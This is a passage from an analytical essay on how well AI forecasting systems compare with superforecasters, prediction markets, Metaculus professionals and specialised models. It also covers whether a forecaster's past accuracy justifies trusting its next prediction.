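A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a small test can miss a real difference. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and these count as much toward their overall score as 521 dataset questions. On market questions, Dominus estimates that the superforecasters did better than the market price by 0.002 to 0.035, and that Cassi did better by 0.006 to 0.040. If the errors in these two estimates are independent, the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is uncertain by about 0.024 in either direction, which is more than the 0.020 by which the superforecasters had led GPT-4.5 overall.

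The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the intervals overlap substantially, that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that they might change as more questions resolve. It also reported that 17 entries were above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking, and that its analysis suggested such early results were robust. Earlier, however, the number of DeepMind entries above the superforecasters in that ranking had fallen from four in March 2026 to one by mid-April.

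### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The newest systems have answered none of the same questions, and the Institute acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing the two groups grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses, made this its main objection in *Not So Fast* (July 2026).

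The age of the forecasts matters less for market questions than it may seem, because the market price serves as a common reference. The superforecasters did 0.017 better than the market in 2024, and Cassi has since done 0.022 better on a different set of questions. The comparison is valid only if the market was about as hard to beat in both periods and on both sets of questions. Dominus found that entrants in general do best relative to the market when the price is close to 50%, which could distort the comparison if one side answered more such questions. But correcting for the mix of questions improved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

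The age of the baseline makes the published index misleading. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI entry 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and the best AI entry, Cassi, had 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in between. Their index fell because the questions added since April were harder for the market, which raised the average difficulty that the program adds back for everyone. This adjustment also made AI's improvement look small. Without it, the best AI entry went from about 0.002 worse than the market price to 0.022 better.

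A stronger objection is that the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment, had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, mostly alone, and with little chance to update their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company uses at least 16 even on a basic job and lets them argue. Research on superforecasting has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to raise this objection, but it is sound, and the baseline is probably below what a good team would achieve.

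A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future*, the Forecasting Research Institute's October article, thought its comparison of LLMs with humans was unfair to the LLMs. The human score is the median of a group's forecasts, which usually beats most of the group's members, so GPT-4.5 on its own was being compared with a crowd. The complaint was fair in 2025, but it applies much less to Cassi, whose system is itself a crowd of LLMs.

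The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. It doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

### Questions that a database can answer

LLM systems can look up far more data than people, which helps with dataset questions, such as those about share prices or inflation. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this advantage and considers market questions the better test, because they often require judgment about events without a close precedent. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and one later overtook them on market questions.

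Good Judgment replied that many market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples, which the Institute had used, were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It argued that paying clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks on which there is little data. It also pointed out that developers now know which data series the questions come from and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024.

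Good Judgment didn't count how many market questions are of this kind, so it's hard to say how much they affect the ranking. Dominus reports a related figure, that about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Traders consider these questions nearly settled. If the price is 3% and 3% of such events happen, the market's average penalty is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. Even someone who knew every outcome in advance could beat the market by only that 0.029, so most of the chances to show skill are in the other half.

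This objection weakens the general claim that AI matches superforecasters more than it weakens the case for using these systems. A buyer who wants to know where a price or an interest rate will be next month has good reason to care about dataset questions. But she also needs to know whether a cheaper statistical model would do as well, and she can't learn that from the superforecasters' scores.

### Copying the market price

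Entrants in ForecastBench's main ranking receive the market price on market questions and can repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had done almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Half were within half a percentage point of the price, and on 26 of 122 questions the two were identical. This explained why GPT-4.5 was still the best LLM on market questions after newer models had joined the ranking.

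Cassi used the market price more openly. Bastani and colleagues describe a final step in which an LLM compares Cassi's forecast with the price and reconsiders the forecast if the two differ a lot. This step improved the overall score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap to the superforecasters at the time.

In August 2026 Dominus compared the market with every entry that had at least 50 resolved market questions, 527 in all. For each entry, Dominus averaged the difference between its penalty and the market's, then repeatedly redrew the questions at random to estimate how far luck might have moved that average. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

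The correction is necessary because some entries will seem to beat the market by luck. Without it, 437 entries were clearly below the market and 90 weren't. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, each would still have a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck, so we'd expect about two to pass. Two did, Cassi with a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' median with 0.017.

Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out for its high rank on many of the same questions. An entry picked for its good score was probably somewhat lucky, and retesting it on largely the same data doesn't remove that luck.

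The scores appear to use a newer reference price than the one entrants were shown, though Dominus describes the two as the same. ForecastBench shows entrants a price from ten days before the deadline but measures difficulty by the price on the deadline. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on the same questions. An entry that copied the price it was shown would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the newer price. Some of the 442 may have been no worse than the price they were shown, and Cassi and the superforecasters beat that price by more than the test suggests.

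The broad finding still holds when forecasts are compared with the older market price. Copying that price every time would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions, and 204 of the 273 entries in the main ranking scored no higher. The superforecasters beat that score by 4.7 points and Cassi by 5.7. Looking up the newer price on the day would have gained Cassi only about 1.3 points, so copying doesn't explain most of its 5.7-point lead.

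Dominus's result doesn't contradict parity with superforecasters, because two forecasters can be equally accurate while neither clearly improves on the market. The human forecasters could also see the market price, and some referred to it when they explained their forecasts. For a user, the comparison with the market is often more useful than the comparison with superforecasters, because if she can see a price, a system that can't improve on it gives her at most an explanation.

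Many questions that matter to an organisation have no market, and the evidence on how well LLMs answer them is poor. The Institute runs its own basic LLM entries twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus calculates that the typical entry scores 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those entries have no search tools or news, so a full scaffold should do much better, but Cassi and the other outside teams have no comparable results without the price. The Institute keeps a separate ranking for LLMs without prices or tools, which Bastani and colleagues considered the better guide to progress on market questions. The Institute has told Dominus that it plans to retire that ranking.

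Good Judgment also cites a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test was a backtest, although the newspaper tried to prevent leakage, and the Fed makes only about eight decisions a year.

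Good Judgment's main example also shows only a small advantage for its forecasters. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates. At 92%, the market's Brier penalty would have been 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little over the market, and they would have received the maximum penalty if they had been wrong.

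### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus's comparison avoids several of these problems because people take part every time. For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters with excellent records on its site, whom it calls Pros. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered the same questions in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

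Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions in the same tournament. This prevents a bot from joining the team because it was lucky on the questions that count. On a question where the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the Pros gave it 75%, and it happened, the bots would score −22. If it didn't happen, the formula would use the probabilities of "no". Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros were ahead.

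| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (estimated) |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1% less. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported the spring result in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) and the summer result in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935.

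The bots seemed to get worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the intervals for those four tournaments overlap, so this may be chance. Their improvement in spring 2026 is too large to be chance. Good Judgment noted in July that the Pros had won all of Metaculus's comparisons "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available but does not hold for spring 2026.

In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. In summer only four did, although Pros took six of the top ten places. These individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, because they compare so many entrants.

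The results apply to the best bots, which most people don't use. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which share one standard prompt. The best of these came second out of 96 in spring 2025 but 18th out of 173 a year later, because other bots had better scaffolds. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has even less scaffolding than Metaculus's bots, which forecast five times on each question and combine the answers.

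Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range. Some of Metaculus's own bots, especially those with weaker LLMs, occasionally submitted such forecasts. The software also stops people from entering them, so the contest is fair. But the scores leave out some of the bots' worst mistakes, which matter to anyone judging the bots' reliability.

The spring comparison had about 100 shared questions, so the uncertainty was still several points either way. The questions resolved within months, so the results don't cover longer forecasts. Metaculus has interests on both sides, since it hires out its Pros and runs tournaments for paying clients, but it published both large human wins and near ties.

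### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public, the first time an AI had done so. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang of Texas spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat the entries of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

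The cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, though it attracted more attention. Metaculus picks its Pros for their track records, while anyone can enter the cup, which has only $5,000 in prizes, so the best human forecasters may not have entered. Nobody had singled out Liang's bot beforehand, and a win by any bot would have attracted the same attention. If 300 equally skilled forecasters entered and 30 were bots, a bot would win one cup in ten by chance.

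The scoring also rewards whoever is closest to the right answer for longest. A bot can forecast as soon as a question opens and revise its answer every day, while people with jobs may not have time until the weekend. Constant updates are useful to some users, but they can raise a bot's score even if its forecast on a given day is no better than a person's. Entrants can also copy the community's combined forecast, which Metaculus normally shows them after a time on its main site. That forecast has ranked among the site's ten best over every two-year period since 2016.

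Robert de Neufville, who works with the startup Preseen, makes a similar distinction in his newsletter, Telling the Future. Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup, but he calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He does think the systems are now close to skilled people in forecasting ability. The next Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027. Another good result for the same bots would be stronger evidence of skill than the September win, because this time people can name them in advance.

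By November 2026, some commentators were claiming more than parity with the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI forecasters "equal or beat" them on ordinary forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the cup. "Equal" is a fair reading of ForecastBench and of Metaculus's two latest comparisons, but AI is clearly ahead only in the cup. The article adds that nobody has yet shown that the skill carries over to conditional questions, about what would follow if something else happened.

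### Trading profits and the sale of forecasts

Some developers cite their trading profits as evidence that their AI can predict events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls a startup founder telling him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander acknowledges that luck could explain the stock market result, but he believes both founders. The Hindustan Times reports what seems to be the same Kalshi result, but puts it at $1.94 million. It credits the result to one of the developers behind Preseen and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

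If every bet were fair, a trader would have at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million before going broke, whatever the betting strategy. But Alexander heard about this case because it had worked. Traders whose bots lost their $35 usually don't talk about it at conferences, and nobody knows how many there were. A very lucky trader who bet aggressively with a small real advantage could also have won far more than the quality of the forecasts would suggest.

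Profits are also a poor measure of accuracy. A trader chooses which questions to bet on and how much to stake, and can profit by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else. A user who brings her own questions can't choose only the ones on which the system has an advantage. Preseen's bot finished outside the top five in the September cup, despite the developer's record on Kalshi.

FutureSearch, the startup that came fifth in the cup, offers better evidence because its portfolio has a stated starting date and value. The company started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June, bet on questions where its AI's forecasts differed from the market price, and had gained 6% by September. That is respectable, but three months is a short time, and the total doesn't show how many separate bets produced the gain. A complete list of the bets, with the forecast and market price at the time of each, would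 let an outsider calculate Brier scores for both and see whether the forecasts were better.

Most publishers of these records have a commercial interest, including the forecasting companies Cassi, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes ten minutes, while a forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At those prices, the startups can win customers from Good Judgment if buyers believe their forecasts are about as accurate as the superforecasters'.

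## How language models compare with specialised models on the same task

Denning's alternative to LLMs is a plain feedforward network, so testing his advice means giving an LLM and a simpler model the same data, not comparing the LLM with superforecasters or market prices. Researchers have done this most often with numerical series and patient records. Specialised models have usually beaten chatbots on patient records and have led less consistently on numerical series, but few of the winning models are plain feedforward networks.

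### Taking the language model out

Several teams have built LLMs into programs that forecast time series, which are regular measurements of one quantity, such as electricity use, road traffic or an exchange rate. The program cuts a series into short stretches and converts each into numerical input like the input an LLM normally gets from words. A final layer then turns the LLM's internal state into a forecast. The teams hope that a network trained to continue sentences will also be good at continuing a series.

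Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested whether the LLM improved forecasts in three LLM-based systems, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, by removing it. In one version they left it out entirely, and in two others they replaced it with a single small layer that had never processed any text. They compared errors on held-out data, typically 20% of each series, across 13 datasets and two error measures. One of the three simplified versions had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons with Time-LLM, 22 of 26 with CALF and 19 of 26 with OneFitsAll.

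These counts make the LLMs look worse than they were. Each system was compared with three simplified versions, so if all four had been equally accurate, a simplified version would have come first about 19.5 times out of 26. The result for OneFitsAll is what would be expected by chance. Deleting the LLM from Time-LLM without replacing it reduced the error in 16 cases and increased it in nine. Time-LLM also did worse in this rerun than in its developers' paper, and the errors published there were lower than those of the best simplified version in nine of 16 comparisons.

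The evidence that the LLM contributed little is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Tan and colleagues also tested CALF with random numbers in place of the weights its LLM had learned from text. Versions with random starting weights and versions with the original weights each came first in eight of 16 comparisons. On weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simplified versions took about two minutes.

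Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that such tests were too small to show what LLMs can do. They trained on 55 datasets together and held out seven others. In their preferred design, the version with a pretrained LLM had the lowest error on six of ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. The result on familiar datasets is hardly better than a coin toss, but the result on new ones suggests that training on text helps with unfamiliar series. A fair coin would still give at least six heads in seven tosses about 6% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and notes that a fair comparison must use the same preprocessing and the same tuning effort.

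The LLM in Qiu and colleagues' study was GPT-2, from 2019, and it didn't write its forecasts as text. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) gave leading chat models a series of numbers as text and asked them to continue it. The data came from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task showed how the target had responded to several changes in conditions, and the model had to predict the response to one more change. The score, called skill, was the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeated the last value.

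Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70%. The best time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of numerical series, scored 61% to 65%. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 43%. All the models did much worse when the new conditions lay outside the range in the history, scoring between −7% and 50%. Simple regression's score dropped the most.

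Ashok and colleagues didn't tune XGBoost, and they built the data from tidy relationships that real systems may not have. Most of them work at Google, which makes Gemini and one of the time-series models. But they generated the tasks themselves, so the LLMs can't have memorised the answers, and the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that LLMs are bad with numbers.

### Inflation and job postings

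Alexander Denev's firm, Turnleaf Analytics, sells inflation forecasts from machine-learning models that are simpler than LLMs. He told Risk.net, in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, that the errors of LLM-type models were "very large" by comparison, but the article gives no figures. He argues that a model with few parameters adapts faster when the economy changes. This is plausible, but simple models also missed the sharp rise in US inflation in 2021.

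*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) compares forecasts of average US inflation in 2021 based on data up to December 2020. A standard equation predicted inflation from its own recent past. Five machine-learning methods, including a feedforward network with three hidden layers, could draw on 128 economic series. The LLM forecasts are averages from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, which received the same data and a short description of the economist they were to imitate.

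| Method | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Equation fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.52% |
| Average of five machine-learning methods | 3.00% |
| LLMs as an economist who began in the mid-2000s | 2.42% |
| LLMs as an economist who worked through the 1970s | 3.87% |
| Equation fitted to 1973–1980 only | 6.19% |
| Actual inflation | 6.93% |

The paper doesn't give the feedforward network's own forecast separately, but the average that included it was worse than the simple equation's forecast. Inflation was low in most of the training years, so the methods predicted low inflation. The equation did much better when fitted only to the oil-shock years. Choosing those years benefits from hindsight, although the paper recounts a similar forecast from May 2021.

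The LLMs' training data almost certainly covered the inflation of 2021, yet their forecasts were far too low. Changing only the description of the economist in the prompt moved the forecasts by 1.45 percentage points. Measuring an LLM's error therefore requires keeping both the model and the prompt the same, and the result may not apply if the request is worded differently.

In a backtest, a neural network designed to forecast inflation predicted its rise somewhat better than professional forecasters had. *Deep-π* (2026) reports that in early 2021, two versions of the network would have predicted inflation of 3.8% and 3.9% for the following year. The professionals expected 2.2%, and the outcome was 7.3%. The professionals were better at anticipating the later fall.

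None of these tests was prospective, but *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale. When asked to forecast from past dates, ChatGPT was about as accurate as existing benchmarks. The real-time result is the most direct evidence here against using a general chatbot to forecast inflation. Giving the chatbot the latest figures automatically might fix the staleness, but that would be a different system and would need its own test.

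Better specialised models exist, though the best-documented one relies on feedback that Denning distrusts, using its own predictions as inputs when it forecasts several months ahead. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) describe this small recurrent network in *MACROCAST*. They first trained it on artificial series, then adjusted it for each test date using only the economic figures that forecasters had at the time, before later revisions. It beat a simple equation based on the latest value in about 80% of the combinations of economic series and lead time, and it matched or beat Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model 120 times its size. The developers ran this test themselves, but their precautions against leakage are unusually thorough.

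Despite its title, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero and colleagues, 2024) tests time-series foundation models, which are trained on numerical data and are not conversational. Carriero and colleagues report that combining these models with traditional economic methods worked better than using either alone.

For job advertisements, the result depended on how often the forecasts were made. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) gave three LLMs an index of online job advertisements in 55 US sectors for 2020 to 2023 and asked them to forecast it for 2024 and 2025. The models' training data stopped in late 2023, so it couldn't include the outcomes. The baseline forecast was the average of the three latest values.

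On quarterly figures, the baseline was much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 526 against 1,206 for the best LLM result. The square roots give typical errors of about 23 and 35 points on the index. On yearly figures, GPT-4o mini was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 656 against the baseline's 1,525, or typical errors of about 26 and 39 points. However, a three-year average is slow to follow a change of direction, and Osborn and colleagues don't report how well repeating the 2023 value would have done. The LLMs were also small or already old by 2025.

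One of their prompts asked for growth factors, such as 1.05 for a 5% rise, and they multiplied each forecast by the next factor. On quarterly figures, GPT-4o mini's mean squared error was then about 2 × 10²⁹, although the median was only 1,600. Perhaps the model sometimes gave the level of the index, such as 105, instead of a factor, and the multiplication compounded the mistake. Denning worries about this kind of amplified error. A program could catch it by rejecting impossible values, but only if someone thinks to add that check.

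### Chatbots and patient records

Hospitals already use conventional models to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared such models with 15 LLMs on seven clinical prediction tasks, using three measures of accuracy. The LLMs received each patient's details in a prompt, with no training on the task. An LLM beat the best conventional model in only one of the 21 combinations of task and measure, where Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.854 and a random forest, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.847. This narrow win could easily be due to chance, because the study tested 15 LLMs.

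Researchers got a similar result when they used smartphone sensor data to forecast the severity of people's mental health problems. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models for Mental Health Forecasting* (2026) scored models on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best model, a transformer trained on the sensor data, scored 0.58. GPT-4.1 and several versions of Qwen3 scored about 0.44, even with worked examples in the prompt. Most of the traditional methods also scored higher than these LLMs.

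Weaker studies also favour specialised models. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a random forest was the most accurate at identifying heart disease, but the LLMs were tested on only 30 patients. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, a test that small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The paper still calls LLMs preferable in practice, partly because they can work from a written description of the patient.

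In all three studies, the conventional models learned from many patients whose outcomes were known, while the LLMs had at most a few examples. The results therefore give a hospital with good records reason to train a model on them, but don't show which architecture it should choose. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports that an LLM also improves when trained on known outcomes. The team turned completed patient records into questions, with earlier notes as background and later notes as answers.

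### Transformers trained on medical histories

In 2023, Lavender Jiang and colleagues at New York University described an early model of this kind, NYUTron, in *Nature*. They trained a transformer on millions of clinical notes from their hospitals, then trained it to predict particular outcomes, such as whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. NYUTron processes a note in one pass and outputs a probability, without generating text. On past readmissions, it beat a conventional model by about five percentage points on the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

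In a later prospective test on 29,286 discharges between January and April 2022, NYUTron had an AUC of 79% and flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 patients who returned. But only about one in five of the patients it flagged came back, so it must have flagged about 13,000, or 45% of all discharges. A hospital might accept that rate of false alarms if the follow-up is cheap, such as a phone call, but probably not if it is an expensive intervention. The test also took place in the hospital system that supplied the training notes, so it is weak evidence of how well NYUTron would work elsewhere.

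Delphi-2M, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is closer to an LLM in design. They modified GPT-2 so that its tokens stand for diagnoses instead of words, each paired with the patient's age. Given a medical history, the model estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and the time until the next diagnosis. It can then add a simulated diagnosis to the history and repeat the process, as an LLM does with words.

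The team trained the model on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and held out another 100,000. Its average AUC on the held-out group was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. They then ran it unchanged on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where the average fell to about 0.67. The model was about as accurate as existing risk scores for many single diseases, but a standard blood test predicted diabetes better. These AUCs are moderate, and UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the British population. Still, users can see how much accuracy the model loses when predicting further ahead and in another country.

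Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Shane Waxler and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the records of 118 million patients. The models generate many possible futures for a patient, token by token. The estimated probability of a heart attack, for example, is the share of those futures that contain one. On 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat models trained separately for each task. Epic stands to gain from this result, but each forecast is a number that a hospital can compare with its own records.

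Denning is therefore right that specialised models are valuable, but wrong about what makes them testable. Delphi-2M and Epic's models have the feedback loop he objects to, as do the weather networks he approves of. Their developers were still able to validate them by the procedure he describes, because the inputs have a fixed format and the records eventually contain the outcome.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

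A written description of a new experiment doesn't fit into a fixed list of numbers, but the experiment's results can be measured. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) compared how well LLMs and neuroscientists predict such results. They took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each with a changed result. An LLM's choice was the version to which it assigned a higher probability, so it didn't have to generate any text. The LLMs identified the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing.

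The abstracts might have been in the LLMs' training data. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing how predictable each text was to an LLM with how well an ordinary compression program could shorten it. A memorised text, such as the Gettysburg Address, is far more predictable to an LLM than its compressibility would suggest, and the abstracts didn't show this pattern. The check is indirect, but the LLMs also did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, which suggests that they were using the background and methods.

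In a follow-up study, Luo and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on neuroscience papers. It roughly matched human experts at picking the real result from two options, but did worse than the larger LLMs. This task is much easier than predicting a result with no options to choose from.

Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and compared the predicted effect sizes with the 476 measured ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. It was 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in the training data, and this is strong evidence against memorisation.

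A correlation can be high even if every prediction is double the true effect, and GPT-4's predicted effects were generally too large. Hewitt and colleagues could correct this by scaling the predictions down. The predictions were also considerably less accurate on a separate collection of large experiments, many of which tested ways to change what people do outside a survey.

### When a plain network is possible

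A researcher who wants to predict the result of a new experiment can't easily follow Denning's advice, because she has no table of similar experiments to train a plain network on. The difficulty is greater for one-off political and economic events. Thirty years of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions would give her only about 240 examples, from periods with very different economies. Even if she used all 240 for testing, leaving none for training, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error rate only to within about nine percentage points. She could also test an LLM on thousands of other questions, but she would have to assume that its error rate on them also applies to its predictions of Fed decisions.

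## Whether a good record carries over to the next question

Anyone who tests an LLM on thousands of old questions and then relies on it to predict the next Federal Reserve decision is assuming that the new question is like another draw from the same pool. Statisticians call the formal version of this assumption exchangeability. Questions are exchangeable if shuffling them wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of errors. If that holds, the model is likely to do as well on a question that comes after the testing as on one that was part of it.

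If the assumption holds, it supports a guarantee about a single new case. Suppose a tester has 99 penalties from past questions, and the new question will add a hundredth. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, the new penalty is equally likely to have any rank (ignoring ties), so it has a 1% chance of being the worst and a 10% chance of being among the ten worst. This is true of any model, from a queueing formula to an LLM.

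The assumption can fail because the mix of questions changes. Suppose 90% of the test questions are routine and the model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other 10% are unusual and it gets 40% of them wrong. The tester will measure an overall error rate of 8.5%. A user who asks as many unusual questions as routine ones will get an error rate of 22.5% from the same model. She can work this out in advance only if the tester reported the two rates separately.

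A good record can also fail to carry over because the world changes and an old pattern stops leading to the right answer. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, gives the example of shops' demand forecasts, which were accurate until the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought. Fraud detectors had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but during the pandemic many honest customers started gardening. Reweighting the old test results wouldn't have helped, because the old data contained nothing like the new behaviour.

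Exchangeability is easier to defend for a system with narrow inputs. A weather network receives only states of the atmosphere, and next winter's will mostly resemble those of past winters. An LLM accepts any question. Zhou, Casares and colleagues point out in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026) that a general-purpose model has no single task or distribution of tasks. Users also have less reason to consult an LLM about an event that already has a market price, so their questions are probably more obscure than those in the tournaments.

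Even on one narrow test, a model's average score is weak evidence of whether it will answer the next question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, some of the same researchers (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) give the example of the LLM DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a well-known American mathematics competition. Used as a prediction, that figure gives the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest, and it is a poor guide to the model's average on other mathematics tests.

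### Choosing the record that counts

The most relevant part of an LLM's record is usually also the smallest, which is known as the reference-class problem. Suppose an LLM has answered 1,000 forecasting questions, of which 100 were about elections and 10 were about elections in countries with few opinion polls. A user wants a forecast for another election in such a country. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 4 percentage points for the error rate on all the questions, 14 points for elections, and 43 points for elections with few polls. There is no record at all for the user's exact prompt on that date.

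Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, faces the same difficulty, because philosophers have to say which process they mean. Buijsman argues that the process "believing whatever this program outputs" is too broad if it covers every possible input. He cites an experiment on a program that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misidentified them in 97% of possible poses, for example labelling a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

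Narrowing the process to whatever affects its accuracy goes wrong too. Buijsman shows this with an example from another philosopher, Jack Lyons, in which someone multiplies two positive whole numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, so the method is right 1% of the time over all pairs up to 10, 25% of the time over pairs up to 2, and always over the single case of 2 × 2. A tester who keeps narrowing the class will end up with one class of successes and another of failures, which doesn't help predict whether the method will get the next case right.

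Buijsman's solution is to choose the range of test cases without looking at where the process succeeds, and to restrict it by both output and input. If a program reports a hammer, the tester would look at cases where it reported a hammer and cases where there really was one, including those it missed. She would then keep only inputs that resemble the present one. A program that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the worst-served group, so it could justify a belief about one face and not about another. Buijsman adds that the success must not be accidental, and that it wouldn't be if the training had covered similar cases, but he leaves a full account of this for later work.

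His approach is harder to apply to questions in English. He mentions distance measures that add up differences in quantities such as age and income, but researchers have not agreed on such a measure for forecasting questions. A tester could instead choose a few features, such as the topic, the lead time and the number of polls, before she sees the scores. The choice is partly a matter of judgment, but making it in advance prevents her from picking the class of questions on which the model scores best.

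Statisticians reduce the trade-off between relevance and sample size by combining a narrow record with a broad one. Suppose the model was wrong on 3 of the 10 elections with few polls and on 15% of all questions. The tester could treat the broad record as worth 20 extra questions, of which the model got 3 wrong. Her estimate would then be 6 out of 30, or 20%. She chooses the number 20 based on how similar she thinks these elections are to the questions overall, and 10 cases are too few to test that judgment well.

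### Trust based on more than accuracy

The philosopher Durán argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that high accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a program's output. His example is a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When its developers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of his face.

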